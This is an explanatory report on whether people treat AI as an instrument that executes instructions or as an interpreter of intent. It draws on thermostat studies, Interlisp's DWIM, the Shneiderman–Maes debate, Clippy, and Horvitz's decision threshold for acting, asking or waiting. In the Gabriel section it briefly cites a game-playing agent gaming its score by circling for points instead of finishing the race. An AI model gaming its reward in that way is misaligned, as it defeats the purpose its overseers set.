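# How people think of AI: as an instrument to be controlled or as an agent that interprets what they want

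## What a mental model is, and the two models of AI at issue

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do and decide how to act on it. For example, someone who shakes a torch when the beam weakens has a mental model in which loose batteries can cause the problem. The term comes from cognitive psychology, and researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, have applied it to software since the early 1980s. Mental models have new importance in artificial intelligence because of language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. People instruct programs built on these models in ordinary words, which leave a lot out, so they need some expectation of how the program will handle what they haven't said.

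This report concerns two sets of expectations about AI. In the instrument view, an AI system executes instructions as given, so control and responsibility stay with the user. In the interpreter view, the system works out what the user wants and acts accordingly. Mistaken expectations do more harm when people use AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little or no direction in between. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues give an example in their proposal for a 2027 workshop, *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*. Programmers use a file named .gitignore to list what their version-control software should leave out of its records. A programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the listed files may unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company.

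### The user's model, the designer's model and the system

Much of what users know about a system is not a mental model. Carroll and Olson (1987), in *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, described people who printed a file by typing a memorised string of near-nonsense, and more practised people who knew several methods for a job and picked one. Someone with a mental model can "run" it by imagining an action and working out what would follow before trying it. This helps with new tasks and with errors, where memorised sequences fail. Carroll and Olson also complained that writers used the term for too many things. The user, the engineer and the psychologist each hold models, which may be of the task, the interface or the machinery.

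In *Cognitive Engineering* (1986), the psychologist Donald Norman called the designer's conception of a system the Design Model and the user's conception the User's Model. Users build their model from the System Image, which is everything they can see of the product, such as knobs, displays, manuals and error messages. As Norman put it in a later essay, *Design as Communication*, the designer talks to the user only through the product. An earlier chapter, *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), distinguished the system as it really works from anyone's idea of it. It also described users' models as incomplete and unstable, and noted that people mix up devices that resemble each other.

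Norman's own refrigerator shows how a user's model can differ from the way a device works. It had two controls, one labelled for the freezer and one for fresh food, which suggested two separate cooling systems. Norman suspected that there was a single cooling mechanism with a single thermostat, and that one control set the thermostat while the other divided the cold air between the compartments. Temperatures took 24 hours to settle, so trial and error was nearly useless. Essence of Software's *Conceptual models* fairly objects that truthful labels, such as "overall coldness" and "fridge/freezer ratio", would leave the owner no better off, because the controls themselves are unsuitable. Likewise, when people fail to get what they want from a chatbot, a false picture of it is only one possible cause.

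Language models also fit Norman's scheme poorly because it assumes a designer who understands the system. Hoefer (2025), in *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development*, doubts that anyone has a complete conception of a language model. Its workings are opaque, similar requests can produce different outputs, and a company can replace the underlying model without changing what users see on the screen. In a 1986 footnote, Norman also mentioned the model that an intelligent program might build of its user. On the interpreter view, that model is central, because users must now form a model of a system that has some model of them.

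A second distinction is between a functional model, which covers what a system does and how to use it, and a structural model, which also covers how it works inside. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, take this distinction from earlier work by Kulesza and colleagues on a music recommender. A listener with a functional model knows that rejecting a song brings fewer like it, and a structural model adds how the program decides which songs are alike. Structural knowledge does not always lead to better use. In Rismani and colleagues' experiment, people who had received the structural explanation produced letters with more grammatical errors.

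### A wrong model that works: the thermostat

In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) studied what Americans believed about their thermostats. He used interviews with 30 Michigan households about energy in general, longer interviews with 12 people about heating, and two years of hourly thermostat settings that Princeton researchers had recorded in 26 New Jersey townhouses.

Kempton found two theories. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it near the setting. The furnace runs at one constant rate, so a higher setting makes it run longer but doesn't make it produce heat faster. In the valve theory, the dial works like a tap, and a higher setting makes more heat flow per minute. One informant, whom Kempton calls Bill, compared the dial to a car's accelerator. On walking into a cold house, a feedback theorist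 sets the dial to the temperature they want and waits, while a valve theorist may turn it well past that point to get heat quickly and then turn it down.

Heating engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially correct. Kempton estimated, on fairly thin evidence, that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. Two of the 12 informants described all of the valve theory, and at least three more described part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 houses, 62% of residents thought that a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat on full. Among 43 students in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% would have turned the dial past the target temperature to reach it faster. No national survey existed, and Kempton suspected that most people combine the two theories.

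Valve theorists still manage well from day to day. They expect to turn the heat up in colder weather, and in many houses they are right to, because draughts and uneven heating chill the outlying rooms. Setting the dial too high on coming home also makes some sense, because the air reaches the set temperature before the walls, the furniture and the person's clothes do, so the person still feels cold. Valve theorists also expect a lower setting at night to save fuel. It does, though the real reason is that a cooler house loses less heat through its shell. One informant's husband had reasoned from the feedback theory that reheating the house in the morning would use more fuel than the night had saved. However, valve theorists put more effort into adjusting the dial, and they waste fuel if they forget to turn it back down. Kempton concluded that a theory useful for designing thermostats is not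 guaranteed to be a good one for using them.

In *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, Revell and Stanton (2014) found that UK householders had distinct and inaccurate models of their heating. Some of their thermostat models fitted the feedback theory, while the fit with other theories was ambiguous. In *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial*, Aragon, James and Gauthier (2022) followed radiator settings in 47 flats for a year. They classed 49% of households as behaving in line with the feedback theory, 26.5% as adjusting the controls by their own strategy, and 24.5% as hardly touching them.

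Kempton's two theories also differ on whether the person or the device regulates the temperature. Bill thought that a person keeps the temperature steady by balancing the heat coming in against the heat leaking out. Feedback theorists choose a temperature and leave the device to reach it. This is already a form of delegation, because the person hands over both a goal and the choice of steps to reach it. But the goal needs no interpretation, because the person sets it in degrees on the dial.

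### The instrument view and the interpreter view

Suppose a user tells an AI agent on their laptop to "clear out the old files". The instruction is what the user says, and the intent is the result they want, which these words only partly state. "Old" could mean untouched for a year or replaced by a newer version, and "clear out" could mean delete or move to an archive. The instruction is underspecified, meaning that it fits several results and the user would care which one they got.

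Read literally, the instruction triggers a fixed rule, such as deleting every file that nobody has opened for a year. The user can learn the rule and rely on it, but it also deletes the scanned lease and last year's tax return. An agent that reads for intent estimates what the user wants from the words, the context and past behaviour, which is called intent inference. Because the disk is nearly full and this user has always kept contracts, the agent removes duplicate drafts and old installers and leaves the lease alone. If the guess is right, this is clearly better than following the rule. But if the user was about to give the laptop away and wanted the personal papers gone, it is worse, and the mistake is harder to notice because the result looks sensible. The agent could instead ask, before it acts, whether to delete or archive the files and how old a file must be to count as old. The user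 can answer in a few seconds, but the agent must first notice that the instruction is unclear.

A clarifying question fits either view, since a user can see it as a tool's request for missing input or as a colleague checking what they meant. Elsewhere the two views should lead to different behaviour. Someone who holds the instrument view has reason to spell out folders and dates, and to blame their own wording for the lost lease. Someone who holds the interpreter view has reason to explain why they need the space, look over what the agent chose, and blame the agent for a bad guess. The harmful cases are those in which a user gives a loose order to a literal system or a careful order to a system that departs from it.

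Hoefer's team saw something like both habits when it asked 18 people to record their day in a calendar by voice. One participant felt a need to "speak like a computer", while others rambled as if to a friend. The computer science students were the most cautious, although the program generally handled long, disordered stories well. Participants' caution came from their earlier experience with Siri and Zoom's transcripts. This was a small convenience sample, and speaking like a computer may show only that someone doubts the program can recognize speech accurately.

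Both views are mostly functional and have little to do with the inside of the system. Each borrows from something familiar, a tool in one case and a human assistant in the other. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) reviewed 88 studies of people's models of AI and found that the old division into functional and structural models no longer covers the field, because researchers also treat models as analogies or as anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to something that is not human. In *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026) argue that models inherited from predictable machines and from human teamwork both misdescribe current systems, which do some tasks better than any person and fail at others without warning. Their argument is theoretical, but it fits the thermostat case, in which both theories were simplifications and each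 produced its own errors.

### What a system could follow besides instructions

Beliefs about what an AI system does are separate from opinions about what it ought to do. On the latter, Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished six things that designers could align a system with. The old files show how they differ:

- Instructions: the system deletes whatever matches the words.
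- Expressed intentions: it does what the user meant, and spares the lease.
- Revealed preferences: it goes by what the user's behaviour shows, and keeps the photos because this user has never deleted one.
- Informed preferences: it does what the user would want if rational and informed, for instance if they knew that a tax audit was coming.
- Interests: it does what is objectively best for the user, and keeps medical records that the user would rather be rid of.
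- Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that, and keeps a file that someone else depends on.

Gabriel objects to each. Following instructions literally can go wrong. King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and an artificial agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled collecting points and never finished the race. Intentions can be misinformed or harmful, and a fast-moving agent will meet situations about which the user has formed no intention. Behaviour is ambiguous evidence of what people prefer, because many different sets of preferences would explain the same choices. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, so people who have had little learn not to want much. A fully informed person may still want to hurt someone. Acting in a person's real interests can also be wrong, since stealing might benefit them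 but they aren't entitled to do it. Gabriel ends up favouring principles that combine several of these aims. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats the list and notes that developers in practice rely heavily on human preferences, which "may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive".

The step from instructions to intentions, which Gabriel calls the "instruction-intention gap", divides the instrument view from the interpreter view. In the interpreter view, the AI uses the user's past behaviour as evidence of what they want now. This is different from overruling users for their own good, which a person could reject while welcoming an AI that infers their intent.

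People can hold the interpreter view without believing that a machine has a mind. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways an opponent might predict a chess computer's moves. An opponent who takes the physical stance uses the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, and one who takes the design stance uses its program. An opponent who takes the intentional stance ascribes goals and information to the computer and asks what the most rational move would be. Dennett held that only the intentional stance still worked against the best programs, and that adopting it is a practical choice which leaves open whether the computer really has beliefs. One can take this stance even towards a thermostat. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, would reserve it for cases where it reveals a unity in varied behaviour that a mechanical account would miss, as it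 does with an animal that seeks food in many different ways.

### How researchers find out which model a person holds

Nobody can inspect a mental model directly, so researchers end up with what Norman called "a model of a model". In *How to Answer Why*, Schrills and Franke (2020) considered it an open question how to survey users' models validly, and the organisers of the 2027 workshop still do.

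According to the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), researchers usually study a person's mental model through a structured interview or by asking probing questions while the person works at a task. Interviews can miss a model, and they can also lead people to invent one. Bill called himself ignorant about thermostats, then described a detailed theory with rules for use. Later in the conversation he came up with a partial feedback theory to explain his parents' furnace. Seven months afterwards, he told Kempton that the questioning had "forced it upon me" and that he had since forgotten the theory.

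Metaphors are also uncertain evidence of a mental model, because people may not mean them literally. A Michigan farmer said of the furnace that "she'll kick off automatically", and from such remarks Kempton inferred a picture of the thermostat as a little person with a switch. The farmer presumably did not believe this literally. A participant in the calendar study who described the AI as a "friendly, helpful little guy in the computer" may have been speaking just as loosely, and surveys that collect metaphors for AI have the same problem. Some researchers instead ask people for drawings or have them sort cards into groups. The results can be compared across participants, but drawings show a system's parts and their locations better than what it will do next, and some people draw badly.

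Prediction tasks come closest to the definition, because they make people use their model to work out what will happen given some input. But framing affects the answers. The share of Cambridge students who would turn a thermostat past the temperature they wanted ranged from 24% to 46%, depending on which analogous situations the researchers had asked about beforehand. A correct prediction can also rest on a false theory, as when someone who thinks a thermostat works like a valve expects a lower setting to save fuel.

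Records of behaviour avoid the problem of leading questions, and *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues for using how people play a game with or against an AI as evidence, in addition to what they consciously report. But different beliefs can lead to the same action. Bill thought that a high thermostat setting would warm the house faster, but he sometimes refrained from using one out of what he called a "Calvinist or Puritan feeling" that it was sinful, so his settings would have looked like those of someone who held the feedback theory. Kempton conceded that the constant adjustments in one New Jersey house might reflect a domestic quarrel over the temperature. Norman watched people press the ENTER key on one type of calculator more often than they needed to, often while saying they knew this was excessive. A record of their key presses alone would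 have suggested a mistaken belief that they did not hold. Aragon and colleagues drew their care-home percentages from records of settings, so the same doubt applies to them.

In the 88 studies that Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy reviewed, the choice among these methods depended more on the type of system and the habits of the research community than on any theory of mental models. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and the share of people who "see AI as a tool" depends a good deal on how researchers asked. Evidence is strongest when the same people's words and actions point to the same model. Kempton could not check whether they did, because the people interviewed lived in Michigan and the recorded thermostats were in New Jersey.

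## What designers have argued: direct control or delegation

Software designers had to choose between the two views long before language models existed, because every program has to handle invalid input. Most programs of the 1960s stopped and printed an error message. Warren Teitelman, a programmer at the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, thought this was the wrong approach. In *History of Interlisp*, he recalled being appalled in 1960 when a Fortran compiler reported that the word DIMENSION was misspelled on line 70. If the compiler could tell which word the programmer meant, it could have accepted the word and continued.

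### DWIM: guessing what the programmer meant to type

Teitelman's answer was DWIM, short for "do what I mean", an addition to a version of the programming language Lisp. The Interlisp manual's *Background and Acknowledgements* dates it to 1968, and Teitelman's own history dates it to 1970. He had the idea one night at a teletype whose sticking keys doubled letters. He reasoned that any competent Lisp programmer looking on could have seen what he was trying to type, even without knowing what the program was for, so perhaps a computer could too.

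Lisp normally halts when it reaches an undefined name. With DWIM switched on, it instead ran a correction routine that looked for a close match in a list of names suited to the context, such as editing commands or functions the user had recently called. The routine allowed for common typing errors, such as doubled or swapped letters. It could also correct an 8 or 9 typed in place of a bracket because the user had missed the shift key.

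DWIM corrected typed commands more freely than stored programs. In *Automated programmering*, Teitelman (1972) gave the example of a user who types DEFIN. DWIM printed the correction, DEFINE, and carried out the command. When the error was inside a stored program, DWIM displayed its proposed change and waited for a yes or no, but went ahead if the user didn't answer within a set time. Users could also choose between modes, according to the *DWIM* chapter of the Interlisp manual. In CAUTIOUS mode, DWIM asked before most changes to a program, while in TRUSTING mode it made most of them and reported what it had done.

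DWIM inferred intent only in a narrow sense, since it estimated what the user had meant to type but not what result they wanted. In his 1972 paper, Teitelman looked forward to assistants that would go further and represent the intent behind a request, so that users could be less specific and the program could take more initiative. In 1981 he and Larry Masinter, a colleague at Xerox, came very close to the interpreter view when they wrote that DWIM embodied the idea of "an agent who attempts to interpret the user's request from contextual information".

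According to *DWIM*, an entry in the hackers' dictionary the Jargon File, Teitelman wrote the program to fix his own typing errors, and it often miscorrected those of people who typed differently. Some of them called it "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine". The complaint was partly unfair, since users could tell the corrector about their own habits. Teitelman also published counts of how many corrections DWIM made in 11 sessions by eight people, but not how many were wrong. The claim that it almost never made a bad correction therefore rests on its makers' experience.

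The manual argued that even a wrong correction did no harm, because the user would have had to step in anyway and could reverse the change with UNDO, another of Teitelman's inventions. The manual allowed one exception, a correction that set off something destructive before the user could stop it, but said this had never happened. The Jargon File describes such a case at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, where someone typed "delete *$" to remove backup files, whose names ended in a dollar sign. There weren't any, so DWIM, which Teitelman had added to the command program there, interpreted the command as "delete *" and began deleting every file on the disk. The user stopped it after losing about half a dozen files.

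The story is unsourced folklore, but it shows a gap in the manual's argument. The user had made no mistake, because "Delete any backups" is a sensible instruction even when there are none, and a program that took it literally would have done nothing. A wrong guess is harmless only if the input really was an error and the user can undo what the program does next.

Guessing can also hide errors that would otherwise be easy to detect, according to a Lisp textbook quoted by Daly (2023) in *DWIM reference in Lisp In Small Pieces*. For example, DWIM might read a misused hyphenated name as a subtraction and rewrite the user's program to match. DWIM had fallen out of favour by the early 1990s, while UNDO remained in use long afterwards.

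### Shneiderman's case for direct manipulation

The rival approach, direct manipulation, also relies on reversible steps. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, coined the term in 1982 for interfaces in which the user acts on visible objects in small steps and sees each effect at once, such as by dragging a file into a folder. In 1997 he debated Pattie Maes, who built software agents at the MIT Media Laboratory, at two conferences. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates and remains a good guide to the arguments.

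Shneiderman relied heavily on demonstrations. FilmFinder showed 1,500 films as coloured dots, arranged by year and popularity. Users moved sliders to remove films that were too long or of the wrong kind, and the display changed within a tenth of a second. Another display plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how long officials had taken to decide on a treatment plan. Yellow lines appeared, which the team at first took for a bug. Clicking on them showed that one county had brought in a group of people on the same day for possessing narcotics. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate all the patterns people notice at a glance.

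This is a good argument for letting people see their data. It is a weaker argument against delegation, because it concerns discovery, where people don't know what they are looking for until they find it. Someone who asks for old backups to be removed already has a result in mind.

Shneiderman argued in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* that even occasional unexpected behaviour puts people off. They have to stop and see what has changed, they worry about what will change next, and they may not know how to get back to where they were. It helps if the software asks permission first, but this interrupts their work. Shneiderman also doubted that software could easily determine what users intended, or that vague statements of goals would usually be effective.

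Shneiderman cited pilots who switch off automatic controls and owners of video recorders who doubt that they can set a recording as evidence that people avoid complex and unpredictable systems. The second example doesn't support his case, because people found video recorders baffling even though the machines did exactly what their owners' button presses specified. In the position statements for one of the debates, published in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), Maes used the same machines, with their clocks left blinking twelve, to argue that people needed agents.

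Shneiderman also accepted that a system could be complex inside. When a driver turns the key, the car starts, even though the engine's computer adapts to temperature and air pressure. The driver needs the same action to have the same effect. A thermostat meets this need, but a language model that responds differently to similar requests may not, even if each response is reasonable.

Shneiderman said the central issue was responsibility. He argued that people can accept responsibility for what they do when they can see and reverse it, but that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encourages them to blame the computer. In his view, a programmer or an operator is always the cause of a computer failure.

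An incident with Shneiderman's own camera complicates this. Maes had suggested during one debate that its autofocus was a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat was using the camera to photograph the event, and almost all the pictures came out blurred. He didn't know that the camera focused on whatever was in a narrow area at the centre of the frame, and it had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman afterwards accepted some of the responsibility for not explaining the camera, and assigned some to Wexelblat as its user and perhaps some to the manufacturer for providing poor feedback. If responsibility is this hard to assign for a device with one fixed rule, keeping the user in control will not settle who is responsible. The incident better supports Shneiderman's practical advice to show people what the system is doing.

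### Maes's case for delegation

Maes used "software agent" to mean a program that has information about a user's habits and interests, adapts as they change, acts without being asked, and keeps running while the user does something else. She compared it to a travel agent who books tickets based on a client's preferences.

Maes began with how computing had changed. Twenty years earlier, a computer held only what its owner had put there, and most users were professionals. Now it gave access to the World Wide Web, which nobody had organised and which changed all the time, and most future users would have no training. They would also have more to keep track of. Maes expected them to delegate, as overloaded professors do to their students. There are also jobs people don't want to do, however good the interface. Maes would not repair her own car even if it had a perfect interface for fixing the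 engine.

But the need to delegate doesn't show that software should guess what people want, and Maes's own examples mostly separated acting for users from guessing what they wanted. Letizia watched which web pages someone read, then looked ahead through the links on the current page for others that might interest them, such as pages on scuba diving. Firefly recommended films. Both inferred what the user liked but left the decision to the user. Kasbah, which bought and sold second-hand goods, could negotiate by itself within explicit limits. A seller might tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9, and hold out until near the end of two months. Kasbah acted for the seller but had to guess little about what the seller wanted, much like a thermostat. An AI agent that clears out old files both guesses the user's goal and acts on that guess.

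Maes held that delegation works only if users understand what the agent does and what its limits are. This complicates the argument that untrained users need agents, because the people who most need the help are likely to find the agent hardest to understand and are also the least able to notice a bad result.

### What each side conceded

In her position statement, Maes predicted that direct manipulation would "have to give way to some form of delegation", with people no longer taking responsibility for the computer's every move. She was more moderate in the debate, where she called the two approaches complementary. She said that agents needed a good interface underneath, that users had to be able to bypass the agents, and that people should take responsibility for their agents as for any other software.

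Maes made her largest concession when an audience member asked about medical systems and cockpits. She replied that she had deliberately worked on problems where an error, such as suggesting the wrong web page, would do little harm, because it would be very hard to make agents that were always right. Her argument therefore supports software that recommends a film, but not yet software that deletes files or spends money on a guess.

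Shneiderman conceded "half a point", that software could adapt to its users out of sight as long as the interface stayed predictable. He praised Firefly as a lovely direct manipulation interface and said he could find no agents in it. Maes replied that there was an agent behind the interface, monitoring preferences and making recommendations, but that it didn't need a cute character on the screen.

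Maes thought that she and Shneiderman disagreed largely because they were working on different problems. His users were mostly professionals with well-organised data, while hers were occasional users of a disorderly web. She suggested adding an agent to FilmFinder that would highlight films the user might like, without changing the sliders. This seems right, and it means that designers did not have to choose between the two approaches.

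Shneiderman said that interaction in natural language had not been a success, and pointed to several products that had disappeared from the market. It has since succeeded with language models. The failure of those earlier products was much stronger evidence about the technology of their day than about whether people would want to instruct computers in ordinary words.

### The Office Assistant: a prototype and a product

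Microsoft's Office Assistant, usually an animated paper clip that users called Clippy, is the best-known failure of software that offers unrequested help. It appeared in Office 97 and grew out of Lumiere, a research prototype by Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft, who described it in a 1998 paper. Lumiere tracked what people did in Excel, such as pausing or searching through menus, and combined this with any question they typed to estimate which tasks they were likely to be attempting and how likely they were to want help. It also kept a profile of what each user already knew.

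Before building the help system, the researchers had human experts play its part. The experts watched a user's screen from another room and sent advice, but they found it hard to work out what people were trying to do. Wrong advice sidetracked users, who took it seriously and began trying out the features it mentioned. This led the experts to think they had guessed correctly.

The product left out much of this. It used probabilistic methods mainly to interpret typed questions, and simpler rules to decide when the character should pop up with a tip. It kept no lasting profile of the user's skills and used only a few recent actions. People who had written hundreds of letters were still offered help writing one. Users complained about the interruptions, the repetition and the character itself. Microsoft turned the Assistant off by default in 2001 and left it out of Office 2007.

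So the Assistant's unpopularity is good evidence against repeated interruptions that ignore what the user knows, but weak evidence about inferring goals, because the product did so little of it. Early window systems were also unpopular before later versions succeeded. Still, none of this shows that Lumiere would have been popular. Horvitz later proposed a rule for when software should act on a guess, ask the user or do nothing, based on weighing how much an interruption would disrupt the user against its likely benefit.

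### Tool or agent: the dispute since language models

The same argument now takes place in public, in broader terms. On *The Daily Show*, the historian Yuval Harari claimed that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. He warned that it could take power away from people. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) called this view wrong but increasingly dominant.

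Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, distinguishes three ways of describing AI, as a competitor, a collaborator or a tool. Harari's remark is an example of the first. Margaryan rejects it because it moves agency from people to machines, or really to whoever designs and controls the machines. Margaryan also rejects describing AI as a collaborator, because collaboration requires partners with comparable moral agency or responsibility. An agent acts with forethought and intention, and can monitor and reflect on its own conduct. Margaryan argues that machines currently cannot do this, and that AI should remain a tool under firm human control.

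Harari and Margaryan mean different things by "agent". Harari means a system that makes decisions nobody specified, while Margaryan means something close to a person. A program could easily be an agent in Harari's sense but not in Margaryan's. Maes's travel agent reflects a third, more modest idea, which requires only that software act for someone based on their preferences. Margaryan's conclusion is partly about what people ought to do, so it could be right even if machines acquired forethought.

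Users can't predict from either position how an AI system will treat a loosely worded request. DWIM was plainly a tool, yet it guessed what its users meant. A highly autonomous system might still follow its instructions literally. People who agree with Margaryan that AI is a tool therefore have no particular reason to expect literal obedience, although the word "tool" may well lead them to expect it.

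In a 2020 paper and the book *Human-Centered AI* (2022), Shneiderman treated human control and automation as separate dimensions, so a design can have a lot of both. For example, a phone camera sets the focus and exposure automatically while its owner frames the picture and decides when to take it. This extends a point he had partly conceded in 1997. He still objected to describing computers as teammates and preferred terms such as "supertools". His approach works well when designers can say in advance which choices belong to the person. That is harder when people give instructions in ordinary words, because the system has to interpret a request before anyone can tell which choices it leaves open. Developers now try to specify in published rules which choices their models should leave to the person.

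### Where measurement has to take over

Arguments of this kind can distinguish ideas that people often confuse, such as delegating a task and letting software guess the goal. Design history can prove that something is possible. DWIM showed that a program could usefully act on a guess, and the story of the deleted files, if true, shows that the same program could turn a correct command into a destructive one. Neither the arguments nor the history can show how often guesses are useful or destructive.

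Durham, Lamb and Saxe (1982) added a simple spelling corrector to a heavily used interactive program and found that it corrected more than a quarter of users' errors, so automatic correction could evidently help people other than Teitelman. For an AI agent, it would also be useful to know how often it changes an instruction that was right, and how often the user notices in time to undo the damage.

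The 1997 debate had little evidence of this sort about agents. Shneiderman cited a test of EAGER, a program that spotted repetitive actions and offered to finish them, but the test involved only seven people. He ended by pleading with researchers to report on real users doing real tasks. He gave no figures to support his remark about pilots switching off their automatic controls, although researchers can count how often pilots do this and record what happened just beforehand.

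## Theory: when a system should act on a guess about what the user wants

Whether a program should act on a guess about what the user wants depends on how often it guesses wrong, how much trouble a wrong guess causes, and what the user loses if the program does nothing. Eric Horvitz, one of the researchers behind Microsoft's Lumiere prototype, combined these factors in a simple rule in 1999. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, he wanted to get past the choice between direct manipulation and agents. "Mixed-initiative" means that the user and the software can each take the lead.

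### Horvitz's threshold

Suppose that the agent clearing out old files comes to a folder of drafts, which it can delete or leave alone. Let p be the probability that the user wants the folder gone. Let A be the loss from acting when the user doesn't want it, and W the loss from waiting when the user does. Deleting the folder is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)A. Leaving it has an expected loss of pW. Deleting is therefore better when

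(1 − p)A < pW, or equivalently p > A/(A + W).

Horvitz derived this threshold by assigning a utility between zero and one to each of the four combinations of whether the system acts and whether the user wants the action. A is how much utility acting loses when the user doesn't want the action, and W is how much it gains when the user does. Only the ratio of A to W affects the threshold, so the unit of utility doesn't matter.

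If the agent deletes drafts the user still needs, the user spends 0.9 hours getting them back from an office backup. If the agent leaves drafts the user wanted deleted, the user spends 0.3 hours finding and deleting them by hand. The threshold is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75, so the agent should delete the folder only if it is more than 75% sure the user wants it deleted.

The agent could also ask. Suppose that a question takes 0.1 hours of the user's time, including the time to get back to what they were doing, and that the answer is always right. Asking is better than waiting when 0.1 is less than 0.3p, so when p is above 1/3. It is better than acting when 0.1 is less than 0.9(1 − p), so when p is below 8/9. There are now two thresholds instead of one, and the agent should wait below 1/3, ask between 1/3 and 8/9, and act above 8/9. In Horvitz's version, the loss from a question can also be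 larger when the user doesn't want the action.

The loss from a wrong deletion depends heavily on whether the user can reverse it:

| Situation | A | Acting beats waiting above | Asking is best between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery from the office backup | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1/3 and 8/9 |
| Easy undo | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1/3 and 2/3 |
| No copy exists, and the work takes five hours to redo | 5 | about 0.94 | 1/3 and 0.98 |

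An agent that is 80% sure should therefore delete the folder if the deletion is easy to undo, and ask otherwise. Easy undo doesn't change the lower end of the asking range, which depends only on the time lost by asking and by waiting. Asking is not worthwhile at any level of confidence if it loses more time than AW/(A + W), which is 0.225 hours with the office backup and 0.15 hours with easy undo. The Interlisp manual defended DWIM on the grounds that users could reverse its wrong corrections, which amounts to claiming that A was small.

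### LookOut, a calendar assistant that used the rule

Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, an addition to Microsoft's email and calendar program, Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or make an appointment. It used a text classifier that the developers had first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead. If it went ahead, it worked out the date and time from the message, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. If it couldn't identify a particular time, it showed a suitable day, week or month instead. LookOut could therefore do less of the task when it was less sure, an option that the simple rule leaves out.

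The thresholds could also change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window does less harm on a large screen, where it covers less, but more when someone is concentrating on other work, which raises the threshold for acting. Someone in a hurry loses more if the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold. Horvitz's group recorded how long people read a message before opening the calendar themselves. LookOut used these times to delay its offers, waiting longer after long messages. Users could also rate how bad each outcome would be for them or set the two thresholds directly.

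Horvitz showed that the rule can run in working software but not that it helped anyone, because he did not report how often LookOut guessed right. A wrong guess by LookOut produced only an unsaved appointment, but errors in the estimated probability matter far more when the action is irreversible. In the case with no copy of the drafts, an agent that is 99% sure should delete them without asking. If the true probability is 95%, deleting them has an expected loss of 0.25 hours, two and a half times the expected loss from asking.

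### How much a question is worth

Decision theorists call the benefit of an answer its value of information, or how much better the decision would be, on average, with the answer than without it. If an agent is 80% sure about the folder and can restore it only from the office backup, it expects to lose 0.18 hours by deleting it and 0.24 by leaving it. A reliable answer would remove the smaller loss, so it is worth 0.18 hours, and a question that takes 0.1 hours is worth asking. If the deletion were easy to undo, the answer would be worth only 0.06 hours.

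*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this calculation to agents built on language models. The agent assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and simulates the possible answers to several questions. It then estimates how much each question would improve its final choice, and asks the best one if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. It repeats this until no question is worth asking.

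The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The tasks were guessing an animal, diagnosing a medical condition, choosing flights, and shopping from requests with details removed. One alternative was to keep asking questions until the model's confidence passed a fixed cutoff, which doesn't account for the stakes. A correct diagnosis earned ten times as many points as a correct animal, so the same level of confidence could justify a question about the illness but not about the animal. In the game that mixed these two tasks, with a small penalty for each question, the new method scored 14.14 and the best cutoff scored 11.49.

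*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed probability cutoff is sure to be best only under special conditions, such as when nothing else about the action varies. LookOut came close to meeting these conditions because it offered only one service. A general-purpose agent doesn't, since it may rename a file at one step and send an email at the next. Dong and colleagues' method handles this variation better, but it still relies on the model's own probabilities and on a penalty for each question that the researchers chose.

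### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: the user as a teacher

LookOut learned p from people who behaved as if it weren't watching them. A user who knows that a system is learning from them may behave differently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot, which can stand for any AI system. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot starts with a probability for each set of preferences the human might have, and revises these probabilities as it sees what the human does.

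The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour by assuming they pursue those goals efficiently. But efficient behaviour can be a poor way to teach. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee should also show it where the spare coffee is, which they wouldn't do if they were only making themselves a cup.

The paper's main example involves paperclips and staples. The human first makes two items, in any combination, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Two staples are then worth 1.02, slightly more than one of each, which is worth 1.00. But a robot that expects the human to act efficiently will infer a clear preference from two staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. The human therefore does better to make one of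 each, giving up 0.02 at the start.

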